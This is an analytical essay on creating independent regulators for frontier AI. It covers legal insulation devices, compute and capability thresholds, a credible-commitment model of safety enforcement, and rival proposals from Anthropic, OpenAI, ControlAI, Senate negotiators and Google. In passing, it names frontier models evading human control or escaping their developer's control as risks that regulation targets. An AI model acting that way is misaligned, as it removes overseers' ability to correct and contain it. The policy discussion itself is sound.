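# Independent technical regulators for AI safety standards

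## What an independent technical regulator is and what it would decide for AI

An independent technical regulator is a body that a legislature authorizes to make certain technical decisions and legally protects from pressure by politicians and companies. Central banks set interest rates on roughly these terms. Regulators that license nuclear reactors, aircraft and drugs have varying degrees of the same protection. Proposals to create such a body for artificial intelligence concern "frontier" models, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The word "could" matters because nobody knows what a new model can do until somebody has tested it.

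Somebody has to decide which AI models need testing before release and which test results should stop a release. Developers and elected officials could do this, but both have other interests that could lead them to loosen or tighten the standards. A developer earns nothing from a finished model that it holds back, and it may lose customers if a rival releases first. Elected officials have to consider the economy and the next election. President Donald Trump views AI as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But the US government also stepped in twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called improvised regulation.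 A large developer may also want strict standards if its smaller competitors cannot afford to meet them. Advocates of an independent regulator want standards that change only when evidence about the models justifies it.

### The vocabulary of independence

A legislature delegates when it transfers a defined decision to another body, as the US Congress did when it left the certification of aircraft designs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, drew on American administrative law to explain what legislatures gain and risk by delegating. Legislatures create agencies to know more about a subject than they or the courts do, but this gap in knowledge also makes it hard for outsiders to notice when an agency drifts from its purpose. American law therefore requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle"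 to follow.

Insulation is any rule that makes it harder for politicians or regulated companies to change a regulator's decision, such as a term of office that outlasts the president who made the appointment. A minister can delegate a decision to officials without insulation and still be free to overrule them.

The usual terms for how much power a legislature has delegated come from central banking. The Bank of England has operational independence, which means it chooses the technical means to a goal that someone else has set. The British government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank picks the interest rate it thinks will meet it. A body with goal independence chooses the goal as well. The European Central Bank comes close, since the EU treaties require it to maintain price stability and the bank itself decided that this means 2% inflation.

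A legislature might prohibit companies from releasing AI models that give non-experts serious help in making a biological weapon. A regulator with operational independence would then choose the tests, the number of trials and the pass mark. A regulator with goal independence would also decide how much added risk of an attack the public should bear in exchange for a model's benefits. That decision looks political, and it is less clear whether anyone can set a pass mark without also making it.

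Formal independence is the protection written in law, and actual independence is the freedom a regulator has in practice. The two can easily differ, as recent events at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggest. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the small division of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with a September 2026 order, covered in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, that federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes it as an independent division, but two former officials told the news agency that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center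 had also stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. None of this required an act of Congress. Critics fear that officials will mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while other observers think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator consistently favours the interests of those it regulates over the public's. If reviewers at a medicines agency give questionable trial results the benefit of the doubt because they hope to work for drug companies one day, the companies have captured the agency without anyone breaking a law. In AI, critics also suspect that safety rules could entrench the biggest companies. Axios notes that the largest developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers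 would find much harder.

### Eight devices and the pressures they block

Insulation comes from fairly ordinary legal devices. Each blocks a particular pressure and leaves others alone, so legislatures usually combine several.

1. Fixed and staggered terms stop a new government from replacing a whole board at once. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve for 14 years, and one of the seven terms expires every second year. A president in a four-year term can count on filling only two seats that way.
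2. Removal protection is a rule that a president or minister may dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. It blocks the threat of dismissal over an unwelcome decision, and it is the protection at issue in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*. CAISI shows what tenure can look like without a secure term: in April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reports.
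3. A regulator with its own funding does not have to fear a budget cut as punishment. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Authority would live on fees from the AI companies it charters, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Fees take the purse out of politicians' hands, but they help only if the companies cannot withhold them.
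4. Control over hiring and pay guards against a slower danger, the loss of expertise to the regulated companies. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource of all, and note that such people increasingly work in the private sector. An agency that cannot pay them has to take the companies' word for a great deal.
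5. A power to demand information stops companies from choosing what the regulator sees. At present, the same three writers observe, developers in the US grant evaluators access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. The EU's AI Office can insist. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes.
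6. A duty to publish reasons blocks quiet pressure, since anyone who leans on the regulator must also supply an explanation that outsiders can check against the evidence. The White House took the opposite course with its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it finalised in August 2026 and kept to itself, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
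7. Conflict-of-interest rules address money and careers. They may forbid officials to hold shares in regulated companies, impose a waiting period before an official takes an industry job, or limit industry's seats on a board. At the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, governors who represent the public must outnumber those from industry. Even there, the Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests gradually change and the board's priorities change with them.
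8. Court review lets people whom a decision affects challenge it before a judge. This blocks decisions that rest on favour or political instruction and not on the record. A judge need not understand the science: as Caputo explains, the court can check that the agency gave its true reasons and considered all the evidence before it. Review restrains the regulator as well, and a company with good lawyers can use it to delay a decision it dislikes.

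### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A safety threshold is a stated value or test result at which a legal duty begins or the law bars a release. AI laws and proposals mostly use two kinds.

A compute threshold states the value as the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one addition or one multiplication. A common estimate for a language model multiplies the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data this gives

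$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP},$$

slightly above the $10^{25}$ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk.

Compute is attractive because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it measures the size of the effort rather than the danger of the result. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a very large amount of compute as an initial way to find models worth examining, but cautioned that better data or new algorithms can also produce a leading model. Legislators can add other filters. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

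A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do in a test. The US government has one for hacking. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026, security agencies test models on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

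Capability is closer to what people worry about, but it is much harder to measure. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. A certificate issued in March may be of little use by June if the developer has changed the system. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, evaluators also often leave out how uncertain their results are. If a model fails to complete a forbidden task in all of 100 independent trials, for example, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 trials, so someone has to decide which limit to require.

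AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions without a human prompt at each step, are also difficult to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight. These methods miss serious mistakes the agent makes along the way.

A regime can use a compute threshold to identify which models need testing, then a capability threshold to determine which test results stop a release.

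### Four tasks that one body may hold or several may share

Applying a threshold involves writing the standard, testing models against it, deciding whether they can be released, and punishing breaches. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration combines several of these tasks for cars. It prescribes national standards, crash-tests cars with dummies, analyses and publishes the results, and can punish manufacturers and order recalls. But it does not approve each new car before sale, because American law leaves manufacturers to certify their own.

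Anderljung and colleagues divided the work similarly for AI, into setting standards, using registration and reporting to show regulators what developers are doing, and securing compliance. For compliance they considered a supervisory authority with power to punish, and a licence that a company would need before deploying a model, or perhaps before developing one. In their account, a developer might release a model freely, release it with added safeguards, or not release it at all, depending on the assessed risk.

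Giving one body several tasks saves time and scarce staff but removes a check. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the classified threshold and determine which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that no outsider has the standing and expertise to catch an error. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres work under government contract and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The extra step would take time and money, but Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have the secure facilities and staff.

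Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would instead separate safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation from the outset, both structurally and financially. AI companies would not fund the specifications, but industry would pay for shared testing equipment. As a precedent, they cite the credit-rating business, in which bond issuers paid for the ratings. This arrangement undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

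A drawback of separation is that one late or weak participant can hold up the others. This has already happened in the EU, where legislators postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they did so partly because the harmonised technical standards, which private European standards organisations draft, were late, and partly because member states were slow to set up national authorities.

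### The rival designs

By July 2026 the heads of three leading AI developers had each published a plan calling for outsiders to test frontier models before public release. According to Axios, they disagreed over whether government alone should make the final decision. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency modelled on the FAA, with power to block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, whose reviews would start as voluntary and could later become a condition of market access. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries, companies and safety standards. Under a fourth design, government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check developers against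 safety criteria.

Such plans can change a lot when they are turned into legal text. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Baker Botts summarise it, no agency could block a model on its own authority. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

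### Who holds the tasks in December 2026

In the United States, Congress has not assigned these decisions to anyone. The Associated Press reported that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on a federal law by early December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys the proposals before them, which would give the release decision to quite different authorities. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Both officials sit in the president's cabinet, so neither bill would make the decision independent of the White House. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposes an independent AI safety agency.

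For now, American oversight of AI safety is voluntary. CAISI and the NSA test models that companies choose to submit. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, under which they choose their own examiners. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they have agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January 2027.

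The European Commission, the EU's executive, is responsible for more of the four tasks than any American body. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). But the AI Office, which does this work, is part of the Commission and answers to its political leadership. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An independent scientific panel advises the office but cannot overrule the Commission.

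Britain has a well-funded body that tests frontier AI models but no regulator for them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department. Its annual budget is roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and the government's autumn Budget gave it another £120 million (techUK, *Budget Bytes*, 2026). It can evaluate models and propose standards, some of which it plans to publish for international discussion, but it cannot block a release or fine anyone. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Even the institute's warning in November was made public at Burnham's request, after its directors had set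 out the growing risks in a private briefing (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

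## The case for an independent public agency

A government can pass a strict safety rule for AI models, intend to apply it, and still have good reason to drop it when a valuable model fails its test. By then the developer has spent its money, customers are waiting, and refusing approval would mean fewer jobs and less tax revenue. Developers can foresee this, so they have less reason to prepare for the test. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. It is the main argument for giving the decision to a public agency with legal powers, and for protecting the agency's leaders from dismissal and lobbying.

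### Why governments break sensible promises

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people build houses there anyway, dams become the sensible choice, because the houses would otherwise flood. People foresee this and build. The government ends up paying for dams to protect houses it never wanted built, even though it acted reasonably at each step.

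Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). A government can create jobs for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expected. Barro and Gordon wrote its cost in each period as

$$\frac{a}{2}\pi^2 - b(\pi - \pi^e),$$

where $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected, $a$ is how much the government dislikes inflation, and $b$ is how much it values the extra jobs. Once people have formed their expectations, the government's cheapest choice is $\pi = b/a$. But people can work this out too. They expect $b/a$ from the start, so the inflation surprises nobody and creates no jobs. With $a = 2$ and $b = 8$, the country gets 4% inflation at a cost of 16. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would pay nothing.

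Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposes appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. A banker whose $a$ is 4 settles on 2% inflation, and the country's loss, still calculated at $a = 2$, falls from 16 to 4. Rogoff's full model also includes shocks, such as a jump in the oil price, which a good central banker should partly cushion. A banker who cared only about inflation would leave too many people out of work after a shock, so the best delegate is stricter on inflation than the government but still cares about employment.

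### The same problem with an AI model

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A government announces that it will block any model whose developer has skipped certain safety work. The work costs the developer 10, and a block costs it 30. The expected harm to the public is 15 if the model is released without the work and 2 if it is released with it. Blocking a model costs the government 20.

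Suppose the developer presents an unprepared model. The government waives the rule because the harm of 15 is less than the loss of 20 from blocking the model. The developer skipped the work because it expected the waiver, and society bears the harm.

Now suppose the legislature gives the decision to a delegate who counts the cost of blocking at half, or 10. This delegate would block the unprepared model, because 10 is less than 15. The developer would rather spend 10 than lose 30, so it does the work, and the delegate never has to block anything. The total cost is 12, which is the developer's 10 plus the remaining harm of 2.

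Rogoff's warning about excess also applies here. If the delegate counts a share $w$ of the government's blocking cost, it blocks the unprepared model when $20w < 15$ and releases the prepared one when $20w > 2$. Any $w$ between 0.1 and 0.75 gives both results, but a delegate with $w$ below 0.1 would block both models.

A delegate with poor judgement can leave the country worse off than a government that always gives in. Suppose the same delegate, which counts blocking at 10, wrongly believes that a prepared release would cause harm of 12. It now blocks prepared models as well, so the developer loses 30 either way and doesn't do the safety work. The government bears 20, which is more than the 15 from always giving in, even without counting the developer's loss. The delegate might also demand the wrong work. If that work cost 20, the developer would still do it to avoid losing 30, and the total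 would be 22.

Real developers are also unsure what the regulator will do. Let $p$ be the chance of a block that a developer expects if it skips the work, and $r$ the chance it expects if it does the work. It prepares when

$$10 + 30r < 30p, \quad \text{or} \quad p - r > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The agency does not have to be perfectly immune to pressure. But blocking a system for political reasons weakens a developer's incentive to do safety work as much as granting a waiver does, because the developer only cares how much that work improves its chances of approval.

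Recent American experience gives developers reason to worry about both. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This was a trade restriction, not a safety rule, but the administration relaxed it much as the theory predicts. But Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the same administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, a few months after banning the company from Pentagon contracts. A model in which the government always waives its rules is clearly too simple. Still, a developer that watched these episodes could reasonably wonder whether its test results would matter more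 than its standing with the White House.

Barro and Gordon also described a solution that needs no delegate. A government that makes the same promise many times loses its reputation if it breaks the promise once. In the example, blocking the first unprepared model leaves the government 5 worse off than waiving the rule. If the block convinces later developers to prepare, society is 3 better off on each later release, so the gains exceed the government's initial loss after two such releases. Frontier developers release models often enough for this to be plausible. But the officials who take the initial loss have to care about later releases, which may happen under their successors.

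The economist Bennett McCallum raised a harder objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to break its promise is also tempted to overrule its delegate. I think the best reply is that overruling a delegate can be made more difficult than breaking a promise directly. A minister who holds the power personally can waive a rule with a phone call, while overruling an agency whose powers and protections are in a statute may take a new law, with a public vote in each chamber. This argument supports real legal protection for the agency and gives little support to one that is independent in name only.

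### Expertise, continuity and public trust

Even a perfectly disciplined government would need people who understand the models. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said he has never used an AI chatbot, and he told reporters that "Congress is not the expert on this subject" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). A legislature could buy expertise from private testers, but some of the relevant knowledge is secret. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that only the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and its own specialists in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work, a tester may need to compare them with information that no private company is allowed to hold.

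Protecting a commission's leaders from dismissal would be of limited use if its testers were afraid to report what they found, so its experts need protection too. In February 2026 the administration completed Schedule Policy/Career, a policy that lets it strip about 50,000 career civil servants of their protection from dismissal. Opponents are challenging it in court. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, warns in a newspaper column, *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026), that if the policy survives, the government could fire a technician for finding that a favoured company's model is unsafe.

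The argument for continuity is partly commercial. AI companies make investments that take years to pay off, and Mukunda argues that they can plan around a burdensome rule more easily than around one that changes every four years. Democrats just took control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with a Senate majority of 56 to 44. A board with staggered terms would change more gradually. But Mukunda goes too far in claiming that even a bad regime is better than an unstable one, because the country would gain by getting rid of the delegate who demands safety work costing 20, even though that delegate is stable.

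Mukunda cites a Pew Research Center finding that roughly two in three Americans have little or no trust in the government to regulate AI well. He concludes that people want a referee and doubt the current one. That is a fair reading, but the figure does not show whether they would trust an independent agency more. His Boeing example is more persuasive about why companies should care about public trust. Boeing lobbied for looser FAA oversight, two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, and travel sites began letting customers avoid its planes. The FAA had legal powers throughout, so a regulator evidently needs more than legal powers to earn lasting trust.

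### What the proposals would create

Four proposals show how much "government oversight" can cover. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published a plan for federal law in June. ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, proposes a regulator in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. In the Senate, Republican majority leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill's text is not public, so accounts of its terms come from people who described the talks to reporters, as in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

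| Proposal | Power over a release | Leadership | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | An agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on a released model | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI would have to test the model but could not block it | A director under the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet-level official | Money from Congress |
| ControlAI's US regulator | The agency would license developers and could order a shutdown | Commissioners from both parties, with staggered terms | Possibly fees from industry |
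| Thune's bill, as Reuters describes it | The government could block a model, with a role for the courts | The Commerce Secretary | Unknown |

In its framework, Anthropic is more tentative than Amodei, who wants an FAA-style agency. It presents a range of options for blocking powers and suggests that policymakers could begin with something lighter. Under the main option, developers would publish their own risk assessments and hire an independent evaluator to review them. The agency could then act if a report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if a model was found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

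Anthropic suggests several limits on the agency. The agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders, and it might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. This rule is valuable because it reduces the chance ($r$ in the example) that a well-prepared developer gets blocked for political reasons.

All of these limits restrain an agency that is too strict, but the commitment problem comes from one that is too lenient. Under the framework, the agency "may" pursue a remedy but has no duty to, so a president who wanted a waiver would only need an agency head who declined to sue. Congress could narrow this gap by requiring the agency to either act on a violation or publish its reasons for not acting.

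The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would put the Commerce Department in charge of halting dangerous models, subject to a judge's approval. It would also forbid every other federal agency to halt a model independently, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the companies could pay them directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, Yeni Şafak reports.

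The draft would also override some state laws. This matters for commitment because a federal waiver is less useful to a developer if states can still enforce their own rules. Yeni Şafak says the override contradicts Anthropic's June statement that states should keep their authority "absent a strong federal law". But the June framework allowed Congress to displace state rules if the federal regime was at least as tough as the framework's strongest measures. The draft probably does not meet that condition, because the agency could not act without a judge, and the framework lists direct powers among its options.

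OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI permanent and require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but could then release the model regardless of what CAISI found. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

This design provides very little insulation from political control, apparently by choice. OpenAI argues that elected governments should decide how fast AI develops, with CAISI supplying independent technical advice. CAISI's director would report to a cabinet-level official, and the White House would coordinate its staff and resources. In the example, the developer would no longer lose 30 for skipping the safety work. It would face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, and would prepare only if it expected to lose more than 10 from them.

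The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that published a commentary on the blueprint, observes that the deadline makes the whole requirement depend on CAISI's capacity. A government that wanted to go easy on developers could leave posts empty and let the deadlines pass, without waiving the requirement. Congress could do the same by withholding money. Gizmodo reported that a House draft in June would have given CAISI $300 million, but the center depends on lawmakers to approve such sums. An evaluator without a veto has some advantages, since companies have less reason to lobby it and may be more open with it. These advantages could make it a good adviser, but they don't solve the commitment problem.

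ControlAI's proposed regulator is the only one of the four that looks like a traditional independent agency. It would sit outside the Commerce Department. The Senate would confirm its commissioners, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of seats. ControlAI models it on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Industry fees could fund the agency so that it doesn't depend on annual budget negotiations.

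Its powers would be broad. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and another for applications built on such a model. Data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than $10^{17}$ operations per second. This last threshold is low, since roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips would cross it. A data centre at the limit would take $10^8$ seconds, or about three years, to reach the training threshold. The agency would therefore have to license many operators who could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

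ControlAI would also ban some systems outright, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI. The ban is meant to stop development of these systems, and no amount of safety work would get them released, so the argument about encouraging developers to prepare does not apply.

The insulation also has gaps. The president would choose the chair, and the paper does not include removal protection, which would be very hard to provide after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A separate AI Security Board would set the thresholds and order shutdowns, but ControlAI does not explain who would appoint it. A footnote allows Congress to leave the agency inside Commerce. In a British paper with the same title, ControlAI would turn UK AISI into a regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The regulator would have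 similar licences, but the paper states no rules on funding or appointments. It would have far more power than UK AISI has today, with no clear protection from the minister above it.

**Thune's bill.** The senators' draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test the models. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and most of the regulator's discretion would lie in deciding that. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block the release of some models, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

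Whether the government must win in court before blocking a model would make a large difference. If the government can block first and the company has to sue, the model stays off the market during the case. If the government has to win first, as in Anthropic's draft, the model can stay on the market during the case unless the judge grants a temporary order. The reports leave this open. Either way, court review protects a company from an unjustified block but does little about a secretary who chooses not to block.

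Thune wants a "light touch", and Trump has indicated that he sees no need for new rules. In early September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources considered this bill the only one with a chance before 2027. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Thune's party has since lost its majority, and the FRONTIER Act may have better prospects in the new Congress. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent assessors (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Its Democratic co-author is now reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican partner.

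The Commerce Department appears in nearly all of these plans because it already houses CAISI. But part of its job is to promote American business, and its handling of chip exports has raised doubts about how it treats powerful companies. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, write that the case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the episode does not prove favouritism, but an agency outside the department could more easily avoid this kind of suspicion.

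Some members of Congress want a new agency instead. The most interesting proposal for the commitment problem is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Crowell & Moring, it would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Developers benefit from delay in setting up the regulator under the other plans, but under this one delay would hold them back. That would give them a strong reason to want the agency running, though not necessarily to want it to be strict.

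### Pay, talent and speed

A common objection is that government cannot hire the people it would need. Mukunda acknowledges the gap between a researcher who earns $1.5 million and a government job that pays $150,000. He thinks mission, prestige and unusual problems can make up some of the difference, but that political interference destroys these attractions. If he is right, insulating the agency from politics would help it recruit.

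Money is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. An agency that hired 100 researchers at the full $1.5 million would spend $150 million a year on them. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each spent only $1 billion a year on AI research, a 3% levy on those budgets would cover this. Civil service rules on pay and hiring are a tighter constraint. OpenAI proposes an exemption like the one Congress gave to CHIPS for America, the programme that subsidises semiconductor factories, along with temporary tours of duty for industry experts. These experts would bring current knowledge, but they would also be in charge of testing companies they may soon return to.

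The agency also needs fewer staff because there are few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, at this scale, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. This would not hold if the law covered every data centre with a hundred chips.

Critics also doubt that an agency could keep up with the technology. Congress is unlikely to be faster. Thune and Klobuchar first introduced their bill in 2023 and were still revising it in September 2026. An agency can change a threshold without a new statute, and Anthropic proposes that it review the criteria for coverage every year. But agencies can also be very slow. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical"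 incident. Congress could reduce the risk of delay by writing the first definitions and thresholds into the law and letting the agency amend them.

For individual models, it is hard to decide what should happen when the agency is late. OpenAI would automatically permit release, which rewards anyone who can slow the agency down. Making the developer wait indefinitely would punish it for the agency's failings, and a developer that expects long delays whether or not it prepares has less reason to prepare. American drug regulation offers a compromise. Companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and the Food and Drug Administration commits to target dates, but a drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses one.

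Emergencies call for a faster procedure. Anthropic suggests an agency facing an imminent catastrophic risk could impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could act within hours on incomplete evidence, and a mistaken order would expire without anyone having to convince the agency it was wrong.

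## The case for an industry-funded standards body under government supervision

A public agency would struggle to match what companies pay AI engineers, and the president could dismiss its leaders. Supporters of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) think a private body could avoid both problems. An SRO writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry while a government agency supervises it. Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has used SROs for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. Most proposals for an AI SRO copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for American stockbrokers.

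### How FINRA works

FINRA gets its power from compulsory membership. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must join under federal law, and more than 3,000 belong. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and expulsion usually puts a broker out of business. Members pay fees that rise with their revenue, staff and trading, so FINRA does not depend on Congress for money.

Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have worked with one recently.

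Suppose FINRA wants brokers to keep longer records of the advice they give. Its staff draft a rule, the board approves it, and FINRA files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC publishes the draft for comment and then approves or rejects it. It usually has 45 days to decide, but it can extend this to about eight months. If the final deadline passes without a decision, the law treats the rule as approved. The SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's existing rules, although Thomas says it rarely does so.

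FINRA's examiners inspect firms and its lawyers bring charges. If a firm contests a charge, a FINRA hearing officer and two panellists, usually from the industry, hear the case. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

### Two plans from Google

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Every company that has developed a frontier model would be a member. Google would first define frontier models by a compute threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. It would soon replace this with a capability threshold based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Independent directors and industry representatives would share the board, in proportions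 Google leaves open. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise the organization.

The FARO would begin by checking procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check its compliance. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also have to attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Audits of the models themselves would begin once the FARO had adopted technical standards. Google lists what a framework must contain, including risk thresholds and protection against theft of the model, but the developer would pick the thresholds, so it could set lenient ones and pass every early audit.

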